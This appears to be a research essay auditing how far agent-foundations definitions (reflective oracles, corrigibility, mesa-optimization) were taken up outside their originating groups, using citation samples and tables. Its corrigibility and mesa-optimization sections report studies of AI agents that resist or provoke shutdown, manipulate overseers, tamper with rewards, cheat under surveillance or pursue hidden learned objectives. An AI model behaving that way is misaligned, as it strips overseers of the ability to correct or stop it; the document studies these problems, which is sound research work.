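This explains an existing concept in a new way. The main application to a problem that game theorists already had came a year later, in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016). In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had studied players who repeat a known game indefinitely and learn about each other by updating probabilities. They proved that the players approach a Nash equilibrium if each initially gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that meets this condition. A player who considers every strategy in a set and works out the best response often ends up with a strategy outside the set. Her opponents, who consider only strategies in the set, then give her actual behaviour zero probability.

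For example, the condition holds in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for the set of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round or until the opponent betrays, and then always betray. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is another strategy in the set. If tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the set no longer meets the condition. Later papers by Nachbar and by Foster and Young proved that several desirable features cannot coexist in a set that meets the condition. Marcus Hutter, who studies mathematical models of ideal AI, included the problem in a 2009 list of open questions.

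Leike and colleagues considered all strategies that a program can compute with the help of a reflective oracle. This set meets the condition because it includes every computable strategy and also the best responses, which a program can find by using the oracle to compare the values of different actions. If the players do not know which game they are playing, best responses can still go badly, since a cautious player may never try the actions that would correct a mistaken belief. Leike and colleagues showed that players approach an equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true.

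Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. They regard this as important because a program can approximate the solution and improve its answer for as long as it runs. Mercier and colleagues found the same property useless in an inductive logic because they wanted probabilities that someone could use at a known stage of a calculation. Leike and colleagues had a different goal, which was to show that consistent players exist and that programs can approximate them. The same definition could therefore be fruitful for one community and unhelpful to the other.

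The 2016 solution was also incomplete. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2025) write that the earlier paper concentrated on unknown games, and that its statement and proof of a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem were not fully correct. They give a corrected solution that still depends on reflective oracles. Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor also co-wrote the 2016 paper. If many independent game theorists had built on that paper, one of them would probably have found the gap before 2025.

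### An audit of reflective oracles

The literature on reflective oracles is small enough to check work by work. At least eight works from 2015 to 2026 build on the definition or discuss it. Including forum posts and announcements would raise this number, and citation indexes may list papers that are hard to find in other ways.

Much of this literature concerns AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and takes the action with the best expected result. It predicts using Solomonoff induction. AIXI is not computable, so it cannot consider an environment that contains another agent like itself. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) used reflective oracles to define versions that can. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's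 doctoral thesis at the Australian National University (ANU), contains proofs for the grain of truth paper.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, surveys problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, and cites the work on reflective oracles as background. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Wyeth and Hutter, calls the reflective version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. But its own results concern a more direct modification of AIXI, so this citation also counts only as a mention.

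*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a theory of learning among several agents. It adopts the definition and the existence theorem from 2015 and adds a variant of its own. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) asks whether a predictor can learn a pattern that covers only part of a sequence, such as one where every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail at this, but Kusum proves that the reflective version succeeds. Researchers already wanted such a predictor, but reflective oracles are not the only way to get one, because an adjusted version of ordinary Solomonoff induction also learns these patterns.

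The table uses collaboration distance from Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, and the five-step scale for use and mention.

| Work | Distance | Employer, funder or other tie | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and colleagues on AIXI (2015) | 0 | MIRI | 4 |
| Leike and colleagues (2016) | 0 | MIRI (two of three authors) | 5 |
| *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) | 1 | Joint work with MIRI researchers | 5 |
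| *Embedded Agency* (2019) | 1 | MIRI | 1 or 2 |
| *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) | 1 | Joint work with Taylor | 2 |
| Wyeth and colleagues (2025) | 0 | Taylor is an author | 5 |
| *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) | Assumed unconnected | None assumed | 4 |
| Kusum (2026) | No known link | Mentored by Wyeth on a fellowship | 4 |

The assumption about *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is the most generous possible. If any of its authors had written a paper with Hutter, who has now written one with Taylor, the distance would be 2 or less. Funding records could change the result only for this work, because the other seven already have another kind of tie.

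Excluding connected works step by step leaves very little:

| Works kept | All works | Use (steps 4 and 5) | Needed (step 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| After removing works that share an author with the definition | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| After also removing works at distance 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After also removing works with other ties | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three works at step 5 also amount to one result. The thesis supplied proofs for the 2016 paper, and Wyeth's forum post *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem* describes the 2025 paper, which had not yet appeared in a journal, as in effect a journal version of the 2016 paper.

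The exclusion of *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* depends on when Wyeth and Hutter began working with Taylor. The paper came out in May 2025, three months before their joint paper with Taylor. But the manuscript of the joint paper is dated September 2024, so the three were probably already working together. Counting only public papers would put the distance at 2, through Hutter's earlier papers with Leike, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* would remain for one more round of exclusions.

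These exclusions are too severe in one respect. Five of the eight works have a first author who had written papers with Hutter or was working with one of his co-authors. Two have a first author from MIRI, and one is assumed to be unconnected. The effective number of groups is 1/[(5/8)² + (2/8)² + (1/8)²], or about 2.1. That is low, but most of the later work does not come from MIRI. Hutter had listed the grain of truth problem as open six years before anybody defined a reflective oracle. Leike, then a student at ANU, worked on the problem with two of the people who had the tool, and researchers around Hutter were still using it ten years later. Leike's collaboration brought the definition into an academic group, but it also makes that group count as insiders.

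This is better evidence than the single work left at the bottom of the table, because it shows a definition spreading to people who already had a use for it. However, it comes from only one academic group, whose interest in idealised agents is close to MIRI's. None of the eight works is a paper from an economics journal, although Kalai and Lehrer published the original problem in one. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford institute that also studied risks from AI, praised the 2016 result as a rigorous and general foundation for studying problems with several agents, but it did not use the result, so its praise does not make up for the lack of economics papers.

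### Mathematicians recruited by the safety case

Kusum is hard to classify by authorship alone. She wrote the paper by herself, and collaboration distance would show no connection between her and the people who proposed the definition. But she wrote it as a project for PIBBSS, a fellowship programme connected with AI safety, and one of her mentors was Wyeth, who had co-written the paper that supplied her main construction. She already had these ties when she took up the definition, so she counts as an insider.

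A harder case is a mathematician with no ties who takes up a definition because an argument about the dangers of AI has persuaded her. Levine hopes his survey will recruit such mathematicians to AI safety. He describes a "civic" approach in which mathematicians choose problems partly because solving them would benefit society. Each mathematical section of the survey ends with at least one open problem that requires no experience in the field.

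One of them concerns FairBot. Suppose a formal system has a proof of □*P* → *P* with at most *k* symbols. Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of *P*, and Levine asks how long the shortest one might have to be. An explicit bound polynomial in *k* and the length of *P* would help show how much searching two FairBots need before they cooperate. He also suggests the smaller exercise of programming two simple agents and finding the smallest search limit at which they cooperate.

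Suppose a logician from outside agent foundations reads the survey and proves such a bound. She shares no co-author, employer, funder or forum with the people who defined FairBot, so her paper is outside uptake. But she chose the problem more because of AI risk than because of FairBot's merits. If 2% of such readers would attempt the problem when the definition is fruitful and 1.6% when it is not, one attempt multiplies the odds that it is fruitful by only 1.25. In the earlier example, a stranger's use of a definition for a problem of her own multiplied the odds by 10. If ten readers respond to the survey, their decisions also share a common cause, since Levine chose the examples they all read.

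It is best to count her as an outsider rather than exclude her as an insider, but record that she took up the problem because of the safety case. Many mathematicians choose problems because they want to help with something outside mathematics, and nobody discounts a theorem about epidemics because its author worried about disease. She also has the training to notice a bad definition and no earlier work to defend. Her decision to start is weak evidence that the definition is fruitful, but her theorem should be judged like anybody else's. If other logicians with no interest in AI later use her bound to study the lengths of proofs, that will be much stronger evidence.

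The mathematician Levine chose FairBot as the first main example in his survey and calls the theorem deeply surprising. His judgement is favourable, but the survey explains the theorem and does not use it to prove another result.

### A fair comparison

Logic papers gather far fewer citations than machine learning papers. Eight works in eleven years would be a poor record in machine learning, but the fair comparison is with papers from the same venue and year. The original paper by Fallenstein and colleagues appeared on pages 411 to 415 of the proceedings of LORI 2015, a workshop on logic, rationality and interaction. Someone could find the works that build on each of the other papers in that volume and apply the same exclusions. If most of those papers also had at most one work left, the uptake of reflective oracles would be normal for the venue.

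Comparing the eight works with a typical total of, say, ten, without excluding connected authors, would be misleading if half the works on a typical paper came from unconnected authors. The eight works are also not independent of one another. If they were, the chance at that rate that one or none would come from unconnected authors would be 9/256, or about 3.5%, and the record of reflective oracles would look unusual. If they instead count as three separate decisions, by MIRI, by the researchers around Hutter and by one other group, the chance of one or none rises to 50%. Even a good baseline therefore could not prove that outsiders had been unusually slow to take up the definition.

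FairBot and logical induction each need their own citation baseline. A version of the FairBot paper appeared at a workshop of a large AI conference, Critch's theorem in a logic journal, and the short logical induction paper in a 2017 proceedings volume. Differences in their raw citation totals would partly reflect how often papers in those venues are cited. The longer preprints also attract citations that belong to no venue, so the baselines have to include citations to the neighbouring papers' preprints too.

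Low outside uptake so far does not prove that a definition is barren, because recognition sometimes comes late. Ke and co-authors (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, studied about 22 million papers and gave each a score for delayed recognition. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year, *c*₀, to its citations in its best year, *c*ₘ, which comes *m* years later. The score adds up how far the paper fell below that line in each year *t*:

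*B* = Σ [*c*₀ + (*c*ₘ − *c*₀)*t*/*m* − *c*ₜ] / max(1, *c*ₜ), for *t* from 0 to *m*.

A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0, while one that receives no citations for ten years and then 20 in a single year scores 90. The most extreme cases scored in the thousands. Ke and co-authors found no sharp boundary between these "sleeping beauties" and ordinary papers, so delayed recognition is not exceptional. Many of the most extreme cases became important in a different discipline from the one they first appeared in.

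Open-source game theory, the study of players who can read each other's code, had a slow start of this kind. Howard's paper came out in 1988, but most of the work described above dates from the 2010s and 2020s. Reflective oracles show the same pattern faintly. Of the eight works, one is from 2015, two from 2016, one from 2019, three from 2025 and one from 2026. Treating these as yearly citations gives a score of about 15. Without two of the 2025 works, however, the peak would be in 2016 and the score would be 0. Those two could be the ones by Wyeth and Hutter, so the apparent awakening may have come from a single group of connected researchers.

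The main limit of this argument is that most neglected papers stay neglected. Sleeping beauties are famous because they eventually gained attention, and people seldom write about the far larger number of papers that did not. Suppose that a definition from a small community has a 70% chance of getting almost no outside use in its first decade if it is fruitful, and a 95% chance if it is not. Ten years of almost no outside use then multiply the odds that it is fruitful by 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74. A reader who started at 50% should move to about 42%, which is too high to call the definition barren but gives no reason to expect a late recovery.

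## Uptake in machine learning

The definition of reflective oracles stayed the same when it reached multi-agent learning, but few people used it. The words "corrigibility" and "mesa-optimizer" have spread much further in machine learning, often without their original definitions. A count of papers containing either word therefore measures how widely the term is used, which can differ greatly from how widely its definition is used.

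### The five conditions for corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. To study this mathematically, they chose a small part of it, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. It maximises the expected value of a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a score. The programmers also have *U*ₙ, a first attempt at describing their real goals, which may contain mistakes. They want a *U* that meets five conditions:

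1. The agent has reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It has reason to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises *U*ₙ.

Conditions 2 and 3 are hard to meet together. If the agent values continuing to work at 10 and shutting down at 3, it gains by keeping people from pressing the button. If it values shutting down at 20 instead, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening the programmers.

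The main proposal in the paper, utility indifference, tries to make the two cases equally valuable. Let *U*ₛ be a utility function that rewards shutting down. The agent receives *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button and *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*) if somebody does, where *a* is its first action and

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | not pressed; *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed; *a*].

This agent shuts down on command, so it meets condition 1. But before the command, it behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, so it will not make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that the machines it builds obey shutdown commands. It therefore fails condition 4.

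The agent also tries to manage the news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the formula gives the plan a value of 10. This violates condition 3. By the same reasoning, the agent would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads, which violates condition 2. Soares and colleagues thought the proposal met condition 5 only in an undesirable way, and concluded that the problem was wide open.

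### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, kept the problem but replaced the conditions. Their robot wants to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human stops only the bad action, so waiting is worth 6, which is 4 more than the best alternative. In general, if *u* is the action's value to a rational human, waiting is better by

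Δ = min{E[*u* | *u* > 0] P(*u* > 0), E[−*u* | *u* < 0] P(*u* < 0)}.

This is never negative, but it is zero if the robot already knows whether the action is good. If the robot is certain and the human makes mistakes, the robot does better by ignoring the human. For example, if an action is certain to be worth 10 and the human wrongly stops it one time in ten, waiting for the human reduces the expected value to 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

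Soares and colleagues had already rejected uncertainty about goals as a general solution. They imagined an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction and is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would investigate which drug works better but still resist programmers who tried to stop it from drugging people. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, later described cases in which programmers' errors remove the robot's incentive to obey shutdown commands. The off-switch game is therefore a different account of why a machine would accept correction, one that depends on the machine having a roughly correct model of what people want.

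*The Off-Switch Game* reaches only step 2 on the five-step scale for its treatment of the 2015 conditions, because its theorems would hold without them. However, its authors worked outside MIRI, at OpenAI, the International Computer Science Institute and the University of California, Berkeley.

### Corrigibility in 21 recent papers

The sample consists of 21 papers from 2025 and 2026, found through eleven searches of arXiv, an online preprint archive. The scores below are based on the passages in which each paper discusses corrigibility or shutdown.

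| What the paper does | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the five conditions in a result | 2 | 10% |
| Changes the definition or builds on a changed one | 7 | 33% |
| Mentions corrigibility as background | 5 | 24% |
| Uses the word in a looser or different sense | 7 | 33% |

The sample is not random, and even with a random sample this small, the true share in the first row could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. At least four of the papers are about governance or society rather than machine learning. Without them, the share in the first row is 2 out of 17, or 12%.

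Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates all five conditions. Nayebi first argues that no single reward function can satisfy them across a class of environments in which the agent can, among other things, tamper with its own reward. He then proposes separate scores for deferring to the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task, weighted so that deference takes priority. If task rewards lie between −1 and 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, in that order, can be enough. Compared with acting alone, waiting for the human then gains 14 points for deference and loses at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 points on truthfulness, caution and the task.

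Nayebi proves that such an agent meets every condition except the fourth in a single round, and extends the guarantee to agents that create other agents. But the game is easier than the 2015 model in one way, because once the agent has waited, the human's answer takes effect without any further choice by the agent.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a new formal definition and checks it against the original five conditions. A goal is corrigible in Hudson's sense if the best actions would stay the same were the goal guaranteed to survive updates sent through the proper channels. To construct such a goal, Hudson lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, then rewards it as if it had refused, with a small bonus for accepting. Suppose going straight to a target and refusing shutdown is worth 10, a detour to disable shutdown is worth 9, and going straight while accepting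 shutdown is worth 6. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting becomes worth 10.1, while the detour is worth at most 9.1. Hudson reports that the method meets conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5, and that an extension addresses condition 4.

Both papers prove that a design meets the conditions, so they reach step 4. Rating them at step 5 would be generous, because the theorems concern idealised agents. Nayebi works at Carnegie Mellon University and has no apparent tie to the 2015 authors. Hudson, of the University of Toronto and the organisation Principled Agents, counts as an insider because of a grant from Coefficient Giving, which also funded MIRI. So only Nayebi's paper, one of 21, counts as outside use.

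The seven papers with changed definitions differ in what they keep. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request and drops condition 3, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) leaves out condition 4. Two others start from the off-switch game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses when the game's result holds, and *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the game to more players. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) introduces "structural incorrigibility", in which an agent can no longer learn from correction, whether or not it resists.

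*Utility Engineering* (2025) cites Soares and colleagues but measures something else, namely how language models rate futures in which their own preferences have reversed. Larger models had lower corrigibility scores. The score measures what a model prefers, so a model could score well and still block a shutdown button. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes making corrigibility the only goal of training. It keeps the definition but replaces the word with "anapartistic" in its prompts, because models' existing associations with "corrigibility" were distracting.

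Of the five papers that mention corrigibility, *ShutdownMod* (2026) lists it as earlier theory for a new shutdown test, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes it before presenting a game of its own. The other three explain it briefly: *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) and *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026).

Four of the seven papers in the last row use "corrigibility" as a label in behaviour tests. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) and *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) study ways to change a model's answers by altering its internal activity. The first scores willingness to be corrected from −5 to 5, and the third from 0 to 10. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026)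 credits its definition to a 2023 paper by Perez and co-authors, not to Soares and colleagues. All four treat "survival instinct" as a separate behaviour, so a model could score well on corrigibility while resisting shutdown, even though the first of the 2015 conditions rules out such resistance. The four papers' labels overlap so much that they probably have a common source, so the papers may reflect only one decision to use the word.

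The other three papers use the term more loosely. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) applies it to people willing to revise their categories, and *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) to institutions that can act on justified criticism. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Soares and colleagues but extends the meaning to keeping developers informed and in control. That paper could reasonably go one row higher in the table.

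### What "mesa-optimization" came to mean

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that a training process finds while searching for a model that performs well. The definition concerns internal structure, not behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it does not perform any search.

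The worry is that the objective inside the model may differ from the one used in training. Suppose a system learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it is tested on a blue door. Hubinger said on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that a mechanistic definition lets researchers make many arguments about such systems.

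von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, applied the word to something narrower. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in artificial sequences. They proposed that a trained network fits a small model to each sequence as it reads it, by taking gradient steps that reduce

*L*(*Φ*) = ½ Σ (*s*ₜ₊₁ − *Φ**s*ₜ)²,

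where *s*ₜ is the item at position *t* and *Φ* is the small model's multiplier (a matrix, if the items are vectors). For the sequence 1, 2, 4, this is ½[(2 − *Φ*)² + (4 − 2*Φ*)²]. Starting from *Φ* = 0, one gradient step of size 0.2 gives *Φ* = 2, which correctly predicts 8. They proved that a simplified transformer layer can take such a step and found signs of the mechanism in trained networks. For instance, the early layers combined neighbouring items in the way the theory required.

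This partly fits the 2019 definition, since training produces the mechanism and the mechanism searches over values of *Φ*. But the network may not explicitly represent the objective, because a layer could simply apply the update that the objective implies. The objective is prediction error, which is almost exactly what training minimised, so the problem with red doors is unlikely to arise. Von Oswald and colleagues used the term to emphasise that the network acquires the mechanism through training. If they had written "learned gradient descent" instead, every proposition would remain, so the paper reaches step 3.

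The same paper introduced a "mesa-layer" that solves the fitting problem directly. *MesaNet* (2025) uses the name for a language-model architecture built on this idea. In this architecture, designers build the optimization into the network, whereas Hubinger and colleagues worried about optimization that training might produce unintentionally. Von Oswald lists both papers among his publications, so "mesa" acquired nearly the opposite meaning within one research group.

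Two arXiv searches produced a sample of ten papers from 2025 and 2026, including *MesaNet*. None had a result that depended on the 2019 definition. Four explained, adopted or contrasted it, four changed it or a closely related term, and two only cited von Oswald and colleagues. If a quarter of all such papers had a result that depended on the definition, a random sample of ten would contain none of them about 6% of the time.

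*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) and *AI Deception* (2025) explain the original idea, and *Institutional AI* (2026) adopts its vocabulary. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) analyses a model as if it were an optimizer but declines to call it a mesa-optimizer.

Besides *MesaNet*, the changed definitions come from three papers:

- Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, offers a new measure of agency for detecting mesa-optimizers.
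- *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (2025) infers a "mesa-objective" from models' cheating. Hubinger and colleagues had a separate term, "behavioral objective", for a goal inferred from behaviour alone.
- *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "inner misalignment" for any gap between a trained model and the best possible one, so an image classifier that makes a few mistakes would qualify.

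The two that only cite von Oswald and colleagues are *ATLAS* (2025) and *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026).

Von Oswald and colleagues worked at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich, so judging by employer they were outsiders to MIRI. But citations from AI companies can also come from insiders, so the company's name is a poor guide to independence. Hubinger later joined Anthropic, and Jan Leike, whom the 2019 paper thanks for feedback and who had written with MIRI researchers, has worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

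### Why citation counts in logic and machine learning do not compare

Reference lists in machine learning can be very long. *Corrigibility* has eight references, but *The Veto Variable* has at least 112, *Institutional AI* at least 96 and *ATLAS* at least 88. If a field stays the same size and cites only itself, its papers eventually receive, on average, as many citations as they give. Suppose logic is such a field, with 20 references per paper. Suppose machine learning papers each have 100 references, all to machine learning papers from two years earlier, when the field was half as large. The average logic paper then receives 20 citations and the average machine learning paper 200, whatever their quality.

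A definition from outside both fields can also get more citations because more people might mention it. If one in a thousand of the 55,794 papers in the 2026 conference survey cited corrigibility, it would have about 56 citations. The same rate in a branch of logic with 1,000 papers would produce one.

Many of the weakest citations come from surveys. A broad review such as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* can cover corrigibility in a paragraph. Each survey also gives later authors a convenient list of works to cite.

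Preprints speed up the count because some indexes include a preprint's citations as soon as it appears. *ATLAS* and *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning* still listed the 2023 transformer paper as a preprint two and three years later. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem took three years to go from preprint to journal.

Preprints can also change after people cite them. A workshop abstract for *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, suggests that transformers perform well because of a bias towards mesa-optimization. The abstract of the October 2024 revision calls the mechanism "a subsidiary learning algorithm" and does not use the term "mesa-optimization". Two papers that cite the same title may therefore rely on different claims.

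The share of works that use a definition is a better comparison. For reflective oracles, six of the eight works used the definition. At the rate in the corrigibility sample, it would take about 63 papers to find six uses. This comparison is still rough, because the list for reflective oracles contained works that build on or discuss the definition, while the arXiv searches also found papers that merely used the word.

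### Productive or unusable?

Researchers may change a definition because it gave them a good start or because it did not work. The change alone does not show which, so it helps to look at what they kept.

Soares and colleagues were unsure what corrigible behaviour involved, and expected researchers to eventually represent it in a completely different framework. They wanted to state a problem clearly enough for others to work on it. "The Off-Switch Game" is some evidence that they succeeded, although it also traces the problem to earlier writers, including Alan Turing. The best evidence is that Hudson and Nayebi still used the five conditions as a checklist ten years later.

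There is also evidence that the conditions were not usable as given. Soares and colleagues noticed that conditions 4 and 5 conflict, because an agent that maximises *U*ₙ "otherwise" has no clear rule for how much effort to spend on keeping its successors obedient. If Nayebi's first result is right, Soares and colleagues' original plan of putting everything into one utility function cannot work in general. But that result also uses the conditions, since it could not be stated without them. The conditions seem to have been productive as a statement of the problem, though not as a specification that one utility function could meet.

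The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer has a weaker record. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post, argues that the definition is very hard to apply to most networks. Someone could say that an ordinary statistical regression searches for a good fit, or that a transformer searches when it scans its input, though the post calls this view of transformers unhelpful. Hubinger and colleagues, who proposed the definition, were unsure whether internal search was necessary or sufficient for the coherent but unsafe behaviour that worried them. Later researchers have kept the name but replaced the original test with one based on behaviour, gradient descent or a built-in layer.

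Before extending its work to next-item prediction, von Oswald's group had also shown that transformers can solve regression problems by gradient descent, so its research did not begin with the 2019 definition. The definition has been useful for explaining a possible danger, but the sample suggests that researchers could not use it as given. The best evidence against this view would be researchers finding an explicitly represented objective inside a trained model and using it to predict a failure that the model's earlier behaviour had not revealed.
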